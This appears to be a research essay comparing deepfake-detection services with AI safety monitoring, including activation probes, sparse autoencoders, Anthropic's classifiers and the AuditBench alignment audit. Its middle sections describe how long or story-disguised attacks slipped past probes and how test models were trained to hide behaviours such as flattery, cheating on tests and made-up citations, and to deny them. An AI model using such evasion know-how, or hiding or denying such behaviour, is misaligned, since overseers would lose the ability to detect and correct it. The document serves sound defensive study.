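WITNESS has also tried giving verifiers access to experts instead of a tool. It launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send in suspicious files, and specialists analyse them with their own detectors and explain the results. According to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, the Force had roughly 40 experts in 15 teams. The Force gives priority to local newsrooms with few tools of their own, and anlen said it was less likely to take requests from The New York Times or The Guardian.

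This arrangement avoids much of the access dilemma, because forgers get no detector to practise on and verifiers don't have to interpret a score alone. The experts already maintain their tools for their own work, and the cases can help them improve those tools. After noisy recordings arrived from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some teams updated their models to handle background sound.

A case from Mexico shows how much this can help. Two versions of a picture circulated, one of which seemed to show President Andrés Manuel López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. Journalists ran both versions through several public detectors and got contradictory results, and one detector flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's experts had better tools and reached a firm conclusion about which version was fake.

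Before a general election in Ghana, a detector flagged a recording of the president, but the Force's experts recognised the result as a false alarm. A journalist using the same detector without expert help might have published the result.

### Why experts fail too

WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detectors failed to give reliable results in 36% of the Force's cases. Wider access to the same tools would not have solved these cases. The Force takes difficult files, so the failure rate on everyday material is probably lower. A case counts as solved here if the experts reached an answer, even though there may be no independent way to confirm that answer for a leaked recording.

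Poor file quality was the most common problem, which experts raised in 39% of cases. One video from the Philippines seemed to show the president taking cocaine, but its quality was too poor for the detectors to work. Some experts declined to analyse files of such low quality.

In Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie message seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Detectors could not determine whether it was AI-generated, because radio conversations use a different range of frequencies from the speech in most training data. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) argues that this inconclusive result was better than a bad one.

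The Force also struggled to prove that genuine material was genuine. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of one of his speeches as a deepfake. The event had a large crowd and a sign language interpreter and was filmed from several angles, all of which would have been extremely hard to fake. The experts confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to provide evidence of this from the file. The camera angles and crowd were probably more convincing than any detector's failure to find manipulation.

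### Unequal help

Detectors are much less useful in some countries than in others, even when verifiers there can reach the Force. A leaked recording in Cambodia seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination, but some detectors could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, the national language. In Ghana, experts thought that heavy compression and a politician's darker skin had both contributed to an uncertain result. They had found that popular detection datasets consisted mostly of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label the faces of people who were not white as fake.

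These cases are suggestive, but they can't show how much each problem matters. The Cambodian recording was also noisy and heavily compressed. Researchers would need recordings of similar quality in several languages to separate the effect of language from that of audio quality.

Some detectors compare a suspicious recording with genuine samples of the same speaker. This can work well for a president, but the experts had too few samples to do it for a local journalist in Venezuela. *GODDS* (Postiglione et al., 2025) describes a detection system that also gathers background about the subject of a file. It focuses on famous people, organisations and events because background on them is easier to find. Either method would be less help with a file about a village official or a little-known activist.

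*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that experts sometimes did not know the local language or context and had to rely entirely on the tools. In another case, a native Spanish speaker trained in linguistics helped confirm that a recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales was genuine.

### New problems in 2025 and 2026

The cases from 2025 included more copies of copies. One video of an Israeli strike in Tehran was a recording of security camera footage playing on a monitor. Filming the screen had removed the original file's data and hidden many of the traces that detectors rely on. The clip also showed an explosion, while many detectors analyse only faces.

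Ordinary editing could also cause false alarms. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that prosecutors were using as evidence against protesters. The experts found that it had reacted to blurring and a red circle that someone had drawn to mark a detail. The false alarm could have undermined real evidence in court. The detectors also often had difficulty finding manipulation when someone had replaced only a small part of a genuine photograph.

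Wojciak and anlen say false claims that genuine material is AI-made are growing faster than AI manipulation itself. They give no count, so this is an impression from casework. After floods in Nepal in August 2026, fact-checkers found more genuine videos that people had mistaken for AI, along with AI-generated videos and old footage from other disasters. WITNESS warns in a report on the floods that technology companies have a growing role in deciding what is real. Verifiers already depend on Google, for example, to check for its watermark.

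### How many cases can such a service handle?

The Force can handle very few cases. GIJN reported that the Force had analysed dozens of clips in about a year and investigated six of them in depth. WITNESS later published percentages for roughly two years of cases but no total. The percentages fit 64 cases with ordinary rounding, or 36 if WITNESS rounded two of them down so that each set added up to 100. Either total would mean between one and three cases a month. A larger total is also possible, but the service was clearly much smaller than TrueMedia, which analysed over 200 items a day.

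BOOM alone published more than 200 checks of AI-made material in 2025. The Force could not have handled them all, and most would not have needed its experts. It works better as a last resort for important cases that other methods can't settle. According to WITNESS's *Expression of interest* form, expansion depends on money and the experts' capacity.

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit is open to a much wider public, who can send suspicious audio and video to a WhatsApp number (World Economic Forum, 2024). It opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election, and reviewed hundreds of files in its first months. Because anyone could submit files, staff had to sort through whatever arrived.

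Speed may matter as much as capacity. WITNESS calls the Force's work timely but does not appear to publish how long its answers take. In Slovakia in 2023, somebody released a fake recording of an opposition leader just before the two-day pre-election pause in campaigning, when the law limited what journalists could publish to debunk it. An expert answer that took two days would have arrived too late.

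On 24 September 2026, WITNESS announced its first regional Force, in Brazil, where elections were due in October. Working with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts should reduce the problems with language and context, but much of the misleading material had appeared months earlier. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a study that found at least 40 viral AI-made political images and videos between February and June, many of which detection tools had missed. Brazilian fact-checkers had also found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters, which had attracted millions of views.

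## Do interpretability and monitoring tools face the same obstacles?

Companies that run large AI models want to detect when a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, or when a model has picked up a habit nobody intended. Monitoring means watching a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal signals for signs of trouble. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Like deepfake detectors, many tools from both fields give a score or a clue to someone who then has to decide what to do.

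### What the tools do

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that change from layer to layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to detect something, such as a harmful request. Developers build the simplest kind, a linear probe, by running labelled prompts through the model and fitting a weight to each number in the list. The probe then scores every token in a new prompt, averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold.

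Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the safeguards they built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate language model as small as Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion.

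A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to describe a model's activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a list of many thousands, and to rebuild the activations from that description. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise, so they can tell what the model is representing.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A reasoning monitor, usually another language model, checks this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. The monitor does not need access to the model's activations, but it can miss anything the model doesn't write down.

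A company's developers and safety teams can use probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and reasoning monitors. Probes and reasoning monitors suit live traffic, while SAEs are mainly for investigating a model's behaviour. An outside auditor can use a probe or an SAE only with access to the model's activations, and a reasoning monitor only if the company shares the model's full reasoning.

### Sparse autoencoders lost to a simpler tool

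In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a team that had invested heavily in SAEs, tested whether SAEs could beat existing methods at a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. The team expected a probe built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so cope better with distribution shift.

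They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets that used new disguises. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

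One reason is that the SAEs lost some information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's rebuilt activations, the probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs were more useful for finding a shortcut in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. A probe could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless, much as image detectors learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign that a photograph was real. The team removed such formatting differences before the main test, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe benefited from the cleaning too.

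Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) found that SAEs sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding SAEs to those methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods could also find faults in datasets. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

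Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. It could decide this because it had compared SAEs with a simpler method on a real task. A similar test of a deepfake detector would measure how many more cases a verification desk settles with the detector than with reverse image search alone.

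Probes can also lose such comparisons. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested them on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations better than a probe did. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could warn of a hallucination before the model had written anything.

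### Long prompts defeated the simple probe

Smith and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, but they had avoided disguises that added many tokens, because these slowed down the experiments. The score therefore doesn't establish that the tool is ready for products like Google's Gemini, whose users can submit about a million tokens at once, enough for several software projects with one harmful request among them.

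A team that included several of the same researchers tested prompts of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks.

Averaging a probe's scores over every token can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each while all the others score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would find the request easily, but a single high-scoring token among the 900,000 in a harmless prompt would then raise a false alarm.

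The team solved this by taking a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and using the highest of these averages. This stops the rest of the prompt from hiding a harmful request and makes a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm. The table compares this "rolling" probe with some alternatives. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. The overall error covers all the test sets, including short prompts, and penalises a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

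| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

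Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the rolling design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity.

The probes tested by Kramár and colleagues appear to have come close to the best language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperformed all the language models they tested, but in their main table its overall error is 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%.

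A probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the two tools had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

These failures look much like those of deepfake detectors, which also had nearly perfect scores until researchers tested them on different material. But Google operates the service, so the team knew which kinds of prompt were missing from its training data and could make realistic examples of them. The team found that it could fix most of the long-prompt problem without collecting a new training set.

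### An update can move every score

A probe is trained on the activations of one particular model, and companies update their models often. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested what happens when the model is updated but the probe is not. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, often made the probes worse. The signal usually survived inside the model, but the old probe's direction no longer quite matched it.

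A probe can also keep its AUC after an update and still become unusable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1% to 15%. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006.

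If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. A company that checked only the AUC would not notice that its users were getting far more false alarms.

The repair is simple if the company has kept some harmless prompts. For example, it can run 1,000 of them through the updated model and set the new threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that 1% reach it. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report such a reset, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The reset needs no new labels and no examples of harmful prompts.

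A newsroom could try the same thing with genuine photographs, but they would have to resemble the pictures it receives. Shire and Kim cite a similar study in which the reset worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as the original ones. A company can meet this condition by sampling its own traffic, but a fact-checking desk may receive pictures from any phone or platform.

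Companies may also avoid the problem by retraining the probe for each new model. Shire and Kim assumed that a company would keep its old probe and threshold, which may be uncommon at a lab that builds both the model and the probe. A business that adds its own probe to someone else's open model is probably at greater risk.

Probes have a clear advantage over media detectors because nobody compresses or screenshots the activations before a probe reads them. The closest equivalent is rounding error, which varies with the number of requests a computer processes together and the precision of its calculations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one setting and ran them under others. While a model was writing, 2.8% of the probes' verdicts changed, almost all in cases where rounding had led the model to write different words. When the words stayed the same,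 only about 0.1% of verdicts changed.

### Cheap enough to run on everything

Anthropic had a financial reason to use probes. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that screened for attempts to get dangerous information, especially about weapons, out of Claude. They increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

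In the newer system, a probe scores every exchange between Claude and a user. If the score is high enough, the system runs a separate classifier and combines the two scores to decide whether Claude should stop. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system costs 3.5% as much as the previous generation. If the 23.7% figure applies to the same setup, the new system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

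The effect on refusals is harder to judge. On real traffic in December 2025, the new system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first classifiers, but their own table lists only 0.073% for the previous generation. Two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. The system's main achievement was therefore similar or better protection with much less computation.

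Anthropic used this system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has since extended the approach to cybersecurity. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor for three categories of use. Anthropic also allowed only vetted partners to use the model. The probes at both Google and Anthropic have reached routine use, the last stage on the scale that begins with published code, and none of the partnership deepfake detectors appears to have done so.

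A monitoring tool in routine use can still leave some exchanges unchecked. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. More accurate classifiers would not have helped with any of those exchanges. Accuracy tests do not show whether a monitor is running wherever it should be, so somebody has to check that separately.

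### How many alarms are real?

A monitor that reads all of a company's traffic has the same base-rate problem as a platform that scans every upload, because harmful requests are rare too.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it, and explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

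At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones out of a million, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The urgency score is therefore important because it lets reviewers start with the cases most likely to matter.

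The 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, so both may have missed some of the same conversations. Claude also assesses a conversation it has just taken part in, so if it misunderstood a disguised request when answering, it may misunderstand it again. Still, Anthropic reports that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse its other methods had missed, which is better evidence of usefulness than a test score.

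Anthropic's two-stage system reduces false alarms by having a second classifier check the exchanges that the first-stage probe flags, so the probe's mistakes rarely lead to refusals. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would flag about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500. Most users whose exchanges were flagged would never know.

The 0.05% refusal rate also sets an upper limit on the false positive rate, because even if every refusal was a mistake, the system would have wrongly refused only about 0.05% of harmless requests. A company can calculate this limit without labelling any conversations, since almost all its traffic is harmless. A fact-checking desk can't do the same, because a large share of the files it receives may be fake.

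Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much two tools' mistakes overlap, which nobody appears to have done for deepfake detectors. On attempts to get past the safeguards, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less computation.

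A monitor can score well in tests and still raise alarms that don't improve the outcome. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work in which a critic with an AUC of 0.94 could reduce the success rate when it intervened. Developers therefore need to test the alarm together with the response to it.

### A useful clue may not lead to the answer

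Monitoring tools check for types of problems that developers have already identified. An alignment audit is more open-ended because the investigator looks for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what it might be. Auditing is closer to fact-checking, where a tool's output is one lead among several.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much various tools helped. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or making up citations about AI safety. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

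The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
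| Text completion with help from a second model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages with help from a second model | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words with help from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools got the model to write something other than its usual answers, for instance by continuing a piece of plain text, and did not read the model's activations. A second AI model supplied varied starting points. When the agent had to come up with the starting points itself, these techniques were no better than chat alone.

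Interpretability tools helped the agent audit the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% with an interpretability tool and 40.2% with chat alone. The tools hardly helped on models that had learned from example conversations, and they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing.

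Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it. They suggest three causes, all of which have parallels in newsrooms.

Sometimes the agent did not use a good tool. In one set of runs, text completion was available, but the agent never called it in two thirds of them.

Agents sometimes used better methods less when they had a tool. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. A few journalists in the role-playing game similarly relied too much on a detector.

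Sometimes the agent had the right clue but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never discovered the cheating.

In other cases, a clue did lead the agent to the answer. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight with an SAE that showed features about regulation and criticism of government. It did better still with text completion and help from a second model, succeeding in 15.

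These results come from an AI agent, and people may use the tools differently. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier audit in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The researchers used an agent because human audits are hard to repeat once the participants know the answer. Anthropic has since released much more capable models than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, human auditors still seem to matter. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of research from January 2026, describes an exercise in which automated agents missed subtle sabotage and people had to read the transcripts.

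*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 about two tools meant to show how a model reached its predictions. The participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Since people who built models for a living made these mistakes, a short training course may not prevent journalists from making similar ones. Kaur and colleagues (2024) note that several later studies of both experts and ordinary users also found misuse and excessive trust.

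The 2020 study covered older tools for simpler models, and its participants weren't trying to find deliberately hidden behaviour. It is still relevant because the charts were supposed to make models easier to understand, which is also the purpose of SAE features and a detector's heat maps.

### Why Inspect spread

Inspect is a free toolkit for testing AI models, and it has spread among the outside evaluators it was meant for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it for its own tests and released the code in May 2024. Users can set up a test with several steps, run it on different models, score the results and keep detailed records. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

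In June 2026 AISI reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own testing software. Apollo said that Inspect had features it would have needed months to build, including secure environments for testing agents and tools for interpretability. Apollo now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. METR, another evaluation group, has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code.

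This account comes from Inspect's maker, which had an incentive to choose flattering examples. But Apollo's decision is stronger evidence than a download count, because Apollo gave up its own tool. Inspect also went directly from a trial to routine use at Apollo, the step at which Digger failed at Deutsche Welle.

Inspect resembles keyframe extraction, the most useful part of AFP's plugin, in several ways. It gives evaluators material to examine instead of a verdict, and they can use it for almost any question about a model. AISI depends on Inspect for its own work, so it has a reason to maintain it even if nobody else uses it. But evaluators can usually program and may enjoy improving a shared toolkit, while few of the people in the Nordic fact-checking study could program.

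### Where the comparison breaks

A laboratory that monitors its own model is in a much better position than a newsroom, and an outside auditor is usually somewhere between the two.

| | Laboratory | Outside auditor | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI system | Can run the model and read its activations | Often sees only its answers, unless the laboratory agrees to share more | May not know which generator made a file, or whether one did |
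| Recent examples | Can sample its own traffic and pay experts to label it | Has to make examples or ask the laboratory for them | Has its own settled cases |
| Control over the tool | Can change the probe, its threshold and the model | Can change its own tools but not the model | Usually depends on a vendor |

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes partly on anonymised traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another, and cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the attacks. A university team building a deepfake detector has no comparable supply of files from newsrooms.

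The people who build a laboratory's monitoring tools often work for the same company as the people who use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of its models. If a monitor raises too many false alarms, its users can complain to colleagues who have the authority and the budget to fix it. The deepfake partnerships had to create that relationship between separate organisations, and it often ended when the grant ended.

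A laboratory can also postpone a model to give its safety team more time, but fact-checkers can't delay the next image generator until their detectors are ready. In November 2026, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reported that Anthropic had postponed its next model so that researchers could develop new protections.

Outside auditors depend on the laboratory for many of these advantages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 before release. Their agreements with Anthropic made this possible, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. An auditor without such an agreement may have only the public version of a model, much as a fact-checker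 has only the copy of a video that reached social media.

A probe that works on more than one model could help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes training a probe on an accessible model, then running it on a private one, whose owner would not need to share the model or its data. The researchers made different models' activations comparable by describing them relative to a shared set of reference examples. In one test, they trained a probe on one set of maths problems, then changed both the model and the problems. Its AUC was 7.4 percentage points higher than the 0.63 of a standard probe that had stayed on its original model, but the resulting AUC of about 0.70 is too low to support a strong conclusion. The private model's owner would also still have to agree to run the probe.

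Even a laboratory loses much of its advantage when it looks for behaviour it has never seen. It can collect thousands of requests for help with cyberattacks, but it may not have one confirmed example of a model hiding a goal that nobody gave it. Sheshadri and colleagues had to plant the behaviours in their test models, much as Facebook had to make its own deepfakes in 2019. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

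## How can a research tool be built to be used?

Google, Anthropic and AFP use the tools they maintain. Researchers who build a tool for somebody else have to plan for its use. WITNESS's TRIED benchmark and Solopova's six-step testing process are two proposals for how to do this.

### Two proposals for testing a detector

To develop TRIED, a six-part benchmark, anlen and Wojciak studied cases that WITNESS's Rapid Response Force had analysed between March 2023 and April 2025. They also interviewed the Force's experts and the fact-checkers it had supported. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* puts the number of cases at more than 40.

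| Part | What a builder would measure |
|---|---|
| Real-world performance | Error rates on files as users receive them, such as compressed copies, screenshots and noisy recordings |
| Explanation | Whether users understand what a result means and which part of the file led to it |
| Access | Whether the intended users can afford the tool and run it without programming skills or a fast connection |
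| Fairness | Whether error rates differ by language, region or skin colour |
| Durability | Whether the tool still gets old, settled cases right, and how long ago somebody updated it |
| Fit with other methods | How long a result takes, and whether people do better with the tool than without it |

Some of these checks take little time. In one case that anlen and Wojciak cite, a detector correctly flagged an AI-generated image, then called it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution. A builder could test for this fault in an afternoon. One fact-checker objected to a voice recognition tool because it required knowledge of Python, a programming language. The builders could have discovered this problem by watching one fact-checker try to start the tool.

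Solopova proposes six steps, which apply to tools that check text as well as media:

1. Cross-validate the model, which means repeatedly training it on most of the data and testing it on the rest.
2. Check its calibration.
3. Test it on several datasets that differ from the training data, including old and recent material from different platforms.
4. Look for bias by changing one detail, such as a name or a place, and seeing whether the score moves.
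5. Find out which features the model relies on and ask whether they make sense to fact-checkers.
6. Give the tool to users and retrain it on the real cases they supply. Developers may also have to change how heavily they penalise each kind of error in training.

The third step would have exposed many of the failures in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and *LAION-Mobile* before the detectors were released. The calibration check probably comes too early, since Biswas found that corrections fitted to familiar fakes failed on generators that a detector handled badly. A builder should repeat the check on the unfamiliar datasets.

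Neither proposal comes with evidence that verifiers are more likely to use tools that follow it. TRIED cites DeFake as a tool tailored to journalists' needs, though there is no sign that newsrooms use it routinely.

TRIED also has a checklist with a maximum score of 177. A "yes" earns three points, and a "to do" earns two if the developer gives a reason. A tool that scores more than 143 is rated "truly effective". But the testing questions are worth only 24 points, so a developer who had tested nothing could still score 153 and get that rating. Answering "to do" throughout, with reasons, would earn 118 points and a rating of "moderately effective". Comparing people with and without the tool, arguably the most informative test, is worth three points. The questions are therefore more useful than the total. But they don't cover whether readers can repeat a check with the same tool. One fact-checker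 interviewed by Warren and colleagues avoided paid detectors because of this concern.

### Does designing with users increase use?

There appears to be no study of whether newsrooms are more likely to adopt a detector they helped design. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where electronic record systems log each alert and what the doctor does next.

Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, compared two alerts by randomly assigning 28 US primary care clinics to one or the other. Both alerts reminded clinicians to consider a beta blocker, a heart drug, for patients with a type of heart failure. The software vendor supplied the specifications for one alert. The researchers designed the other with clinicians and patients and tested it with clinicians before release.

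An alert counted as adopted if the clinician did anything other than dismiss it outright, and only the vendor's alert had a dismiss button. By this measure, clinicians adopted 62% of the co-designed alerts and 29% of the vendor's. The quickest way to close the co-designed alert was to accept it. Accepting it prepared an order for the drug, and two clinicians ordered the drug by accident.

The prescriptions are better evidence. Not counting the accidental orders, 15 of the 106 co-designed alerts led to a prescription, compared with none of the vendor's 59. The researchers analysed the alerts as if they were independent, although they randomised whole clinics, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. The trial also can't separate the effect of consulting users from that of particular features, such as the prepared order.

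A similar process failed elsewhere. In an earlier study, a tool helped clinicians decide when to prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections, and they used it in 68% of the cases where it appeared. Mann, Hess and colleagues adapted it for 33 clinics in two other health systems, again with the clinicians' help (*Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool*, 2019). After six months, use was 17% in one system and 5% in the other. The team interviewed more than 75 staff and made further changes, but six months later use had fallen to 14% and 4%.

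Testing before release had found layout problems, such as a score too far to the right for a clinician to notice, but not that many clinicians would see the tool as one more task or that some already knew the rules it applied. Others learned the rules from the tool and then stopped needing it, so low use was partly a sign that it had worked.

User testing may be better for improving a tool than for predicting whether people will want it. In *Integrating Clinical Decision Support Into Electronic Health Record Systems*, for example, users of a hospital risk calculator asked for a percentage risk instead of a points total. This feedback was useful, but a clearer number won't help a clinician who doesn't need the calculator.

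People can also prefer a co-designed product without getting more from it. For *Evaluating Co-Designed vs Researcher-Driven Personalized Feedback Formats*, Poulton, Bowen and colleagues (2026) sent 222 young Australians one of three kinds of feedback about their drinking. Participants liked the co-designed version best, but it did not motivate them to cut down any more than the two researcher-designed versions did. Total drinking fell in all three groups.

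The wider evidence on involving users in design is weak. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep* reviews 38 programmes. Of the 24 that involved users in the design, 16 (67%) showed some evidence of benefit, as did 10 of the 14 (71%) that did not report doing so. The groups are small and were not randomly assigned, so the difference means little. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* (Kilfoy, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) examined 21 reviews and rated all of them critically low in quality. Fewer than half reported how often or how extensively users had taken part.

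Co-design can therefore help, but builders can't assume that consulting users will lead to adoption. They have to measure use after release.

### Which practices have evidence behind them?

Retraining detectors on users' own cases has the strongest support, though the evidence is about accuracy, not use. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* found that it made detectors much more accurate, and some of the Rapid Response Force's teams updated their models after receiving difficult recordings.

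AFP's plugin seems to have benefited from being inside software that people already use, but the medical studies show that this is not enough. All the alerts appeared in the clinicians' normal record system, yet the vendor's alert changed no prescriptions and most clinicians ignored the antibiotic tool.

The histories of the plugin and of Inspect, AISI's testing toolkit, also offer some evidence for naming someone to maintain a tool. Neither history has a comparison group, but it is hard to see how a detector could stay useful for years without a named maintainer.

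Other recommendations are plausible but untested. anlen and Wojciak want each detector to have a factsheet that explains what it can analyse, where it fails and, in general terms, what data its developers used, without details that could help a forger. Such a sheet might have helped the people who misread a detector's result on the Myanmar video. They also advise developers to plan a tool's retirement before releasing it. TrueMedia's users had six days to download their data and would probably have welcomed more notice.

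Solopova also recommends that fact-checkers make up their own minds before they consult an AI tool. This might reduce automation bias, but it could make confirmation bias worse, since some players in the DeFake role-playing game relied too much on results that matched their first impressions. Researchers could easily test this by varying when fact-checkers see the tool's score.

### An illustration: a probe for a safety team

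Suppose a research team has an activation probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe has an AUC of 0.99 on a public benchmark, and the researchers want an AI company's safety team to rely on it. The company and its figures are invented.

The researchers first ask what decision the probe would change. The company handles 200,000 conversations a day, and its reviewers have time to read 300, which they currently choose with a keyword filter. The probe would replace the filter. It would not block any users, so a false alarm would waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

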